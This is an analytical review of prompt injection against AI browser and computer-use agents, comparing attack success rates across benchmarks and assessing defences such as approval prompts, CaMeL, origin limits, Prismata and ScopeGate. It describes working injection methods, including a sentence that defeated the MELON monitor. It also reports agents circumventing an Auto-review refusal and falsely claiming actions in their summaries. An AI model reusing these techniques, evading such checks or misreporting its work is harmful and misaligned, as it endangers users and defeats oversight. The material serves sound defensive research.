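Later figures look much better, but most come from different tests. The table includes results from each company's newest detailed safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Several of the results come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models.

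| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Anthropic's browser cases | 123 cases | Prepared cases | 23.6%, or 11.2% with mitigations |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome, late 2025 | Anthropic's browser environments | 100 per environment | Adapts by combining known techniques | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark for coding, tools and computer use | Up to 15 per scenario | Fixed list of 1,804 attacks | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
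| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's Shade, coding only | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Adapts, but trained against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts, or 2.05% with filters |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Rate per query | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 per scenario | Fixed list of 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 |

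The last column doesn't establish a trend, because even a new edition of the same benchmark can change a model's score. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, rose from 20.0% to 27.0%. Anthropic's September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the models had probably not become weaker.

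Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's newer list, the attack success rate for OpenAI's models fell from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% on a nearly identical list, tested without Anthropic's injection filters, while OpenAI had its safeguards on. Roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched to an older Claude model when another safety filter intervened, but attacks succeeded about as rarely with either model.

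OpenAI's own test also shows a large improvement, from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra. Part of this may come from training on similar attacks, since OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training as well as in the test. TechRepublic adds that such percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

A model that does best on one test can do badly on another. Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model on the fixed list, but Shade's attacks succeeded against it in 9.26% of attempts, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

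An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it does, so a good result in coding is weak evidence that it can safely operate the desktop. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark were in computer use, where the model operates programs through the screen. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time there and 0.3% of the time in coding. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a wider gap. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that in computer use an attacker got through by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

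The best published result for browser agents is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent encounters on the web, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be about 2%. The scenarios may also have been too easy. In its September browser test, Anthropic developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them on newer models. If it tested Opus 5 in the same way, the result shows resistance to attacks written for an older model rather than for Opus 5. However, the replayed attacks worked on some newer models when Anthropic left out the extra safeguards.

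### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once, so a low rate for one attempt can be misleading. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With Astra's rate in OpenAI's test, p is 0.0021:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
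|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

The probability passes one half at about 330 attempts. An attacker can easily make that many attempts by putting a different injection on each of a thousand pages.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one situation out of fifty and never in the rest, its average success rate is 2%, but repeating it 200 times will not make it work in the other forty-nine. The Shade test shows this effect. With filters on, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in 98% of scenarios, or about 39 of the 40, but attacks actually succeeded in 18.

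A test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern when attackers try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred, so it is fairly accurate for a few attempts but overestimates the success rate for many.

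It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each failure will raise p. A defender who notices the failures can lower it again, for example by blocking the attacker's site.

An attacker can also send the same attack to many users, as in Anthropic's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If all the recipients use the same agent, the attack will tend to have the same result for each of them, because the same model is processing the same text. At a success rate of 0.21%, such an email would have about two victims on average, but a particular email might affect nobody or, more rarely, a large share of the recipients.

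### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look far stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. They class ten of these mainly as protection against prompt injection and two as protection against jailbreaking. The developers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

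In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly writes an injection, sends it to the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. One successful injection presented the harmful action as a check the agent had to complete before it could continue with the user's request. Repeating the request, as prompt sandwiching does, doesn't help against this because the agent treats the harmful action as part of that request. The note about a blocked export in Hossen's test worked the same way.

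Training did no better. The attackers' success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% on the standard list to 96%. Many of the successful attacks on StruQ, another trained model, imitated instructions from the developer.

Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. One injection that got past a filter contained a claim that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. Real companies have rules like this, so a filter strict enough to catch the claim would also flag many legitimate documents. Combining filters did not solve the problem.

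A defence called MELON runs the agent twice. The first run uses the user's real request, and the second asks only for a summary of what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the page probably caused it, and MELON reports an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past it by adding a sentence that told automated systems to ignore the other instructions if they were only writing a summary. The agent then misbehaved only in the first run. The attack succeeded 95% of the time.

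The researchers gave themselves advantages that most criminals lack: plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who leaves a comment on Reddit usually gets no such feedback. But the attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacking program had no information about the defence. The people in the contest also found successful attacks in every case, though some had only limited information.

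Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections Google found on public websites were unsophisticated, so a filter that an expert can defeat may still protect many users today.

Work published in 2026 has weakened this finding but not overturned it. Fable 5.1 with its filters stopped about 98% of the attempts in the Shade test, a far better result than the defences of 2025 achieved, even though Shade improves its attacks by trial and error. But the test was easier in one respect than that of Nasr and colleagues, who tuned their attacks to each defence. Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and did not retrain it on Fable 5.1 and its filters. In another respect the test was harder than real life, because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic itself cites the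 2025 study when it warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in such results, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

### What approval prompts stop

An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action and lets the user refuse. In its 2025 pilot, Claude asked for approval by default before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. A prompt can stop an attack that the model and the filters have missed, because the user only has to notice that the action is unwanted. If a manager asks for a summary of expense claims and sees a request to approve claim 318, she can tell that approving it is not part of a summary.

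The approval prompt protects her much less if she has asked the agent to approve every claim that complies with the travel policy, because she then expects a request to approve claim 318. To catch the contractor's trick, she would have to open the claim and check it herself, which is the work she wanted the agent to do.

Approval prompts also cover only the actions that someone has classified as risky. Opening a web page is seldom classified that way, but in an experiment by Lan and colleagues, an ordinary web request leaked the user's secret key.

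In some products, the model controls when the user sees an approval prompt. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that lists when they must pause, and has tested them with and without it in simulated workplaces. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, which made unintended actions likely. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and unintended outcomes of all kinds from 18.8% to 8.0%. With Astra, which had far fewer unintended outcomes without the policy, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data disclosure did not improve. The policy is also text in the model's input, so an injection could cause the model to treat a particular payment as needing no confirmation.

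### Why frequent prompts lose force

Asking users to approve every action would close some of these gaps, but they would soon stop reading the prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval twenty times each working day, or about 5,000 times a year, and one of those requests comes from an attacker. A user who always clicks "Allow" without reading will be right 4,999 times. Checking each request carefully takes time, and nothing in that experience encourages it.

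Liao and colleagues found that such a habit made attacks on OpenAI's Operator almost four times as likely to succeed. They simulated the user, and real people would probably fall somewhere between this user and a perfectly careful one. Willison doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about these risks. A person who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to suspect a polite request to finish setting up an account.

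Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Letting Claude screen its own actions by default makes the remaining prompts more noticeable, but it returns most decisions to a model that has the weaknesses adaptive attacks exploit.

Automated review also depends on the agent accepting refusals. In OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review lets a second model block commands. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while Astra never did. These tests involved no attacker, but an injection could encourage the same persistence.

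### Whether the prompt shows the real action

A user can judge only what the prompt displays. If the agent writes the description, the words come from a model that has just read the attacker's text. In Hossen's integration guide, the harmful step was to send billing events to an outside address. An agent could honestly describe this as "Finish the billing setup", and most users would agree to it. A better prompt would take its details from the request the browser is about to send and show the address that will receive the data.

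The useful details in an approval prompt are the amount and receiving account for a payment, and the recipient and attachments for an email. Even accurate details can fail to alert the user if the attacker has chosen them well. When Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague, a prompt showing the address would have helped only a user who noticed how it differed from the colleague's real address.

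The prompt also has to appear outside the web page. In Hossen's tests, the confirmation was a button on the page, and the agent pressed it. A prompt in the browser's own window is harder for an agent to press, although SquareX's imitation side panels suggest that a malicious extension could display a convincing fake.

Approval covers only the action shown in the prompt, and the agent may do something else afterwards, as Claude did in Zenity Labs' test with Wikipedia. A bug can also remove the approval prompt, as LayerX found when it opened a session in Claude's extension without that step.

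## Limiting the authority an agent can use

Developers can also assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. Ordinary software then allows or refuses each action, so a persuasive web page doesn't change which actions are allowed. It is hard to set a limit that blocks the attacker but still lets the agent finish the user's task.

### Dropping to the privileges of the text's author

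The strictest limit is the rule David C recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Suppose an agent starts with the user's privileges and reads text by the authors a₁ to aₙ. It keeps only the privileges that the user and all of those authors share:

Priv(agent) = Priv(user) ∩ Priv(a₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(aₙ)

An author then gains no authority by deceiving the agent. In the expense example, the contractor can file claims but not approve them, so once the agent has read his note, it can't approve claims either.

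The rule also forbids much ordinary work. The manager could no longer ask the agent to approve the claims that comply with the travel policy, because people without approval rights write those claims. The agent could not answer a customer's email, because the customer has no right to send mail from the user's account. It could not read hotel reviews and then book a room with the user's card.

The agent could still summarise or translate what it had read, as long as only the user received the result. It could also message a colleague and then summarise an article, but not in the opposite order. The Record, a cyber-security news site, reports that David C mentioned a safeguard described on social media, whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

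### A check at the service

Hossen has the service compare certain requests with the user's task, without reducing the agent's authority. His experiment concerns consent phishing, in which an attacker registers a program with a genuine service and persuades a signed-in person to press the approval button on the service's own page. He tested whether text on a different page could get an agent to press that button.

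In the consent test, the user asks only for a summary, but a two-sentence note leads the agent to approve an access review in which a program called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. In the webhook test, the user asks for setup work, and the integration guide supplies the attacker's address.

| Condition | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 (53 approvals and 20 webhooks) |
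| Attack, written policy in the prompt (consent test, Claude Haiku 4.5) | 7 of 10 |
| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| User's task names the action, check at the service | 73 of 73 |

The model had a written policy that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise access. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, and the agent failed to complete one of ten approvals that the user had requested. With so few runs, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

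The same policy looked much stronger on another version of the pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard phrases such as "OAuth consent". A real attacker would not label the note, so a test with these labels can make a defence look better than it is. In a separate test without the policy, asking the reader on the consent page to review the request before approving it made no difference.

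Hossen's check at the service uses a list of what the task authorises, called the authority envelope. The list is fixed before the agent opens any page. Each entry for an access grant specifies the program, the account and the scope (the kind of access), and each entry for a webhook contains the exact address. The service completes the agent's request only if it is on the list. A task that requires only a summary has an empty list, so the service refuses every request for access.

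The check did not make the models harder to deceive. In all 70 attack runs, the agent followed the note and sent the request. Some agents retried after a refusal, but the service rejected all 103 requests.

Hossen also tested a task in which the user authorised Billing Export Helper to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each approval. GPT-5.5 detected the difference in all eight runs and sent nothing. A list that named only the program would have let Claude's approvals through, so each entry has to name the account as well. In a real system, each entry would also have to specify the scope the user wants, because the program requesting access chooses the scope. Hossen's server compared the scope only with its own record of the pending request.

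### What the check assumes

The main experiment used two models, two scenarios and one note per scenario, so 73 out of 73 is not a general success rate. On the labelled pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of ten with GPT-5.4.

The check also depends on a correct list. Hossen's software recognises only the wording he used for the authorised tasks and gives every other task an empty list. Real users phrase requests in many ways, so a product would need a component that turns their words into list entries. Each mistake would block an action the user wanted or allow one the user didn't want.

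Some requests contain too little information for any component to produce the right list. "Complete any pending setup tasks shown in the guide" doesn't include an address, so the service would refuse a legitimate guide's webhook as well as an attacker's. The user would have to repeat the request with the address in it. Hossen did not measure how often this would happen, because every guide in his tests that listed an address listed the attacker's.

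The service also has to know that an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that page text cannot influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agents and the applications, but a public website usually has neither piece of information. For a webhook, the browser could make the comparison instead, because the outgoing request contains the address. For an approval, the browser would need the service's record of which program is requesting what. An attacker might also find another page on the site that has the same effect without the check.

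Even when the service refuses the request, the attack can continue through the agent's summary. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks with the check, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step, usually in the note's own words. In two more, the agent claimed it had already approved the access. A check on agents does not stop a user who follows this advice and presses the button. Hossen therefore recommends that the user see the service's decision directly and that developers treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

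### CaMeL and planning before reading

Hossen's check covers single actions that the user can name. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's whole plan before the agent reads anything from outside. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its three main parts:

- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program. It never sees emails, web pages or other outside text.
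- A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, such as a date or a name. It cannot use any tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The planning model could write these steps:

1. Find Bob's latest email.
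2. Ask the quarantined model which document the email requests.
3. Fetch that document.
4. Send it to Bob's address in the user's contacts.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to Eve, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can only supply the name of a document in step 2. The program has no step that forwards a mailbox, and the planning model never receives the instruction.

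Bob could still ask for "the 2025 tax return", and the program would fetch it. The plan would be unchanged, but Bob would have chosen a file he has no right to read, making the agent a confused deputy. The tags are meant to prevent this. If the tax return's tag lists only the user and an accountant as readers, a policy can make the interpreter refuse to send the file to Bob. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they are labels on data rather than references that grant access.

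*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the guarantee that outside text cannot add a branch to the plan, though it can affect which planned branch the interpreter takes. Someone has to write the policies on data, which are a separate protection.

CaMeL works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow steps in a document. For example, a planning model that has never seen an integration guide cannot write a program for the setup tasks in it. Web pages and desktop applications pose a similar problem because an agent usually looks at the screen before each click.

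### The cost of planning for a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use by having the planning model write a program that prepares for many possible screens. For example, the program might click the button on a cookie banner if one is visible, and otherwise look for the search box. When the program runs, the quarantined model examines the screen to determine which conditions are true and where the buttons are.

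These screen plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo, a simulated test in which agents use tools such as "send email". On a typical run, roughly half of a screen plan goes unused because it covers situations that do not arise.

The agent completed far fewer tasks with the defence. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them (57%) when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) when it had one.

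In the five-attempt figure, a task counts as complete if any attempt succeeds. Users often can't let an agent edit a document or send an email five times and keep the best result, so the lower figure is closer to everyday use. The planning model made a large difference, and models newer than those in the study may lose fewer tasks.

Attackers can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent was following a plan to find and click the cookie banner, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

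Two further defences were unreliable. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, and the other asked a second model to check the result. The comparison caught some fake banners because the code labelled them as advertisements, but it missed others whose code had no such label.

This version of CaMeL had no policies on data. A rule for "send email" can check the recipient, but "click" means something different on every screen. The plan still limits the damage because an attacker can misuse only the actions in it, and a plan for changing a font contains no step that makes a payment.

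### Chrome's limits on origins

Google built a looser limit into Chrome that does not require a complete plan. Parker describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, in which the browser keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from origins on the read-only list, and it can read, click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list.

Suppose the user asks the agent to collect the ingredients from a recipe and put them in a basket at an online shop. The agent needs read access to the recipe site and write access to the shop, but it should have neither kind of access to the user's bank or webmail. An injection in the recipe could then still affect the shopping basket, but it could not send the agent to the user's mail.

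What Google calls a gating function selects the origins relevant to the task without reading untrusted web content. Before Chrome opens a new origin for the agent, a model checks whether it is relevant. Chrome also hides from the agent any frame whose origin is not on the lists. Another rule restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an agent could otherwise leak private data to an attacker by putting it in an address and opening the page.

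A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and can only approve or reject it. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, which protects it from direct injection but leaves it with less context. It might block the agent from approving a claim if the manager had asked for a summary. But if she had asked the agent to approve claims that comply with the policy, approving claim 318 would appear to serve her task.

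Chrome's first version was simpler than the design because, according to Parker, it tracked only the read-writable origins. This mechanism therefore limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins, which is consistent with Parker's account.

Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Google limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but does not say whether the read-only list is now in use. Neither Google post reports how many attacks the limits stop or how many tasks they disrupt. An origin limit is useful only if the browser enforces it on every route to a page, and Zenity's programming-notebook attack got past Google's block.

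Origin limits also cannot separate a good action from a bad one on the same site. If the manager asks only for a summary of expense claims, the expense system could be read-only, and the full design should block the approval. But if the manager wants the agent to approve claims, the agent needs write access, and the browser has no basis for treating claim 318 differently from the others.

### Finer limits inside a site

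*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to a site, which usually show what a click will do. On GitLab, a service for storing code, one type of request adds an SSH key, which lets whoever holds the matching private key access the account's code. A rule can block that request no matter which button or link the agent used.

Rules about the agent's own commands are easier to get around. In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from opening the website Hacker News directly. The agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

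ceLLMate requires each site to publish an agent sitemap, which lists the site's requests and what they mean. Someone the user trusts, such as the site's developers, then writes rules. One rule might allow Amazon orders only below $50. A model selects the rules that suit the user's task, and the best models did this with more than 94% accuracy. The checks increased the time taken by 7.25% to 15%.

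The system does not track whether a stranger's text caused a request, so it would allow a harmful order for $40. It also runs as a Chrome extension and assumes that no malicious extension interferes with requests, an assumption that looks less safe after ClaudeBleed.

*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) works without help from each site. A web page's code has a tree structure, in which a button might be inside a menu that is inside a header. For each button, Prismata gives a model only the user's task and the path from the top of the tree to that button. The model classifies the button as needed or not needed for the task, and ordinary software disables the buttons that are not needed.

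Suppose a review of a bow tie contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review is not on the path to the account settings, so it cannot influence whether the agent clicks the button there. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of untrusted pieces of content were on a path to something the agent could click or fill in. Prismata uses clues such as a "Reviews" heading to detect most of those pieces before the model reads them. It also removes content the task doesn't need and makes other outside content read-only.

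In the main tests, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. This loss is small, but the agent completed few tasks even without Prismata, so the loss may be different for a product that completes most tasks. Prismata handles only text, so it would need changes before it could protect an agent that works from screenshots.

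### Separate identities and narrow credentials

An organisation can also give the agent its own account, as Windows does for Copilot Actions. The organisation can then set different rules for the agent, find its actions in the records, and turn it off without locking out the employee. A service could also use the agent's separate identity to decide when to apply a check like Hossen's. Chrome provides a simpler record in the browsing history, where it marks pages that its agent opens in the background as agent actions.

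According to Berschadski, Chrome's business version applies an employee's access restrictions to the agent. If the employee cannot export a file, neither can the agent. This prevents employees from using the agent to exceed their own rights, but it does not stop the contractor's attack, which uses a right that the manager has.

Identity alone doesn't show whose request an agent is serving. Giving the manager's agent its own account would not show whether she or the contractor had chosen claim 318. Passing on the user's identity does help when a whole company shares an assistant, because the salary database can then check that employee's access rights.

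Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth. OAuth can establish that a user may use a server, but not whether an operation prompted by a given piece of text should have access to a given resource. An agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line can normally use all four at any time, so an instruction in an email could lead it to run a command.

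Semgrep, a security company, proposes giving the agent a separate token for each task. If the user asks for a summary of the first quarter's reports, the agent requests permission to list and read the files in the reports folder for a few minutes. The server issues a token with those limits and rejects any operation the token does not cover. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files, the deletion fails because the agent has no token for it. When the agent gives part of the work to another agent, it can pass on a token for a single file.

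The timing of the request matters because an agent that has already read a malicious report might ask for permission to delete files and describe the deletion as part of the summary. Semgrep has the agent request its tokens before it uses any tools, and the server can apply its own policy to the request. If the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more access, it would have to ask again after reading outside text.

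A short expiry time limits later misuse of a token but does little against an attack that takes seconds. The agent can still misuse any access the token grants, as it can with Dantuluri and Sundi's broker.

Semgrep's proposal has no test results. It would also give little protection at first, because servers would still accept requests without a token and handle them with the agent's full authority. Some evidence supports the general idea. Hossen cites a 2026 study by Hagverdiyev that replayed the same model action under a broad credential and a narrow one, and found that the credential determined whether the action went through.

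### Checking the values in each request

A token for refunds might let an agent issue any refund to anyone. Mellafe Zuvic therefore distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent can use, which he calls capability gating, and deciding whether it can make a particular request with particular values.

He examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them limit the available tools, but by default none checks the values the model supplies against a policy before acting on them. Stripe's toolkit can restrict an agent to certain kinds of action, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model gives it.

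Developers can add the missing check, so the audit does not show that finished products lack it. Mellafe Zuvic also did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

A companion test measured how often deceived models attempted an unauthorised action. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones, with large differences within each group. The rate also depended on the wording of the attack. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of cases when the injection was crude and in 45.9% when it presented the action as part of the user's task. Companies that use cheap models for high volumes of routine work may therefore most need a check outside the model.

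ScopeGate, the program that refused the changed payout account, applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Refuse any tool that is not on the operator's list.
2. Refuse any restricted value, such as an account number, that is not on its own list.
3. Refuse a payment above the limit, or an amount that is not an ordinary number.
4. Refuse an action that needs a unique key if the key is missing. The key prevents the same payment from going through twice.
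5. Allow the request only if it has passed every check, and refuse it if an error occurs.

In another test, Mellafe Zuvic sent two cheaper models a message that looked like a routine update from a finance department. Both tried to change the payout account in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also let through all ten harmless requests, but ten are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work.

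ScopeGate's rules are the same for every task, while Hossen's list changes with each one. If the user asked only for a summary, ScopeGate would still allow a payment below the limit to a verified account, but Hossen's check would refuse an access grant that the user hadn't requested. ScopeGate's rules are easier to write, because a merchant can list its accounts once without interpreting each user's words.

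### What has to change, and at what cost

These defences change the software around the model, the browser, or the service that receives the request, so none of them requires a developer to retrain a model.

| Defence | What has to change | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping privileges | Agent software | Actions that the text's author could not take | Most tasks that act after reading a stranger's text |
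| Hossen's check | The service, and a way to send it the task's list | Access grants and webhooks the task did not name | Users have to give exact details |
| CaMeL for computer use | Agent software | Actions outside the plan | 43% of previously completed tasks lost with five attempts, 72% with one |
| Chrome's origin limits | Browser | Actions on unrelated sites, and in the full design reading them | No published figures |
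| ceLLMate | Browser extension and every participating site | Requests that break a site's rules | Sites have to describe their requests, and tasks take 7.25–15% longer |
| Prismata | Software between the agent and the browser | Use of buttons and text the task does not need | Completed tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6% |
| Separate agent account | Operating system or service | Access beyond the agent's own permissions | Users have to share what the agent needs |
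| Token for each task | Agent software and the service | Access outside the task or after it ends | Services have to issue and check tokens |
| ScopeGate | Software between the model and its tools | Values the operator has not approved | Someone has to maintain the lists |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Prismata's test agent completed few tasks even without protection, while the CaMeL figures are based on tasks the agent could already do.

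A change in the browser can protect its users on thousands of sites without any work by the sites' owners, but it doesn't protect people who use other browsers. A check at the service works with any agent, if the service can recognise the agent and determine what the user asked for. Neither a bank nor a browser developer can assume that the other limits the agent.

Combining defences can cover some of these gaps. In the Reddit attack on Comet, a limit on origins should keep the agent out of Gmail, because summarising a Reddit post does not require the user's mail. Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard would add a second obstacle by asking the user before data from Gmail goes into a Reddit reply. Neither would stop an attack in which the injected text, the private data and the harmful action are all on one site, but a check on the action itself, such as Hossen's or ScopeGate's, could.

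These checks are weakest when the user wants the agent to choose. When the agent is booking a hotel, for example, a fake review could lead it to the attacker's hotel. Villa and colleagues treat fake reviews as a problem that least privilege can't solve, because the agent needs to read reviews to do the task. Software can still limit the harm by allowing only one booking, refusing any price above the user's limit and keeping the agent out of the user's mail, though the attacker might still get the booking.
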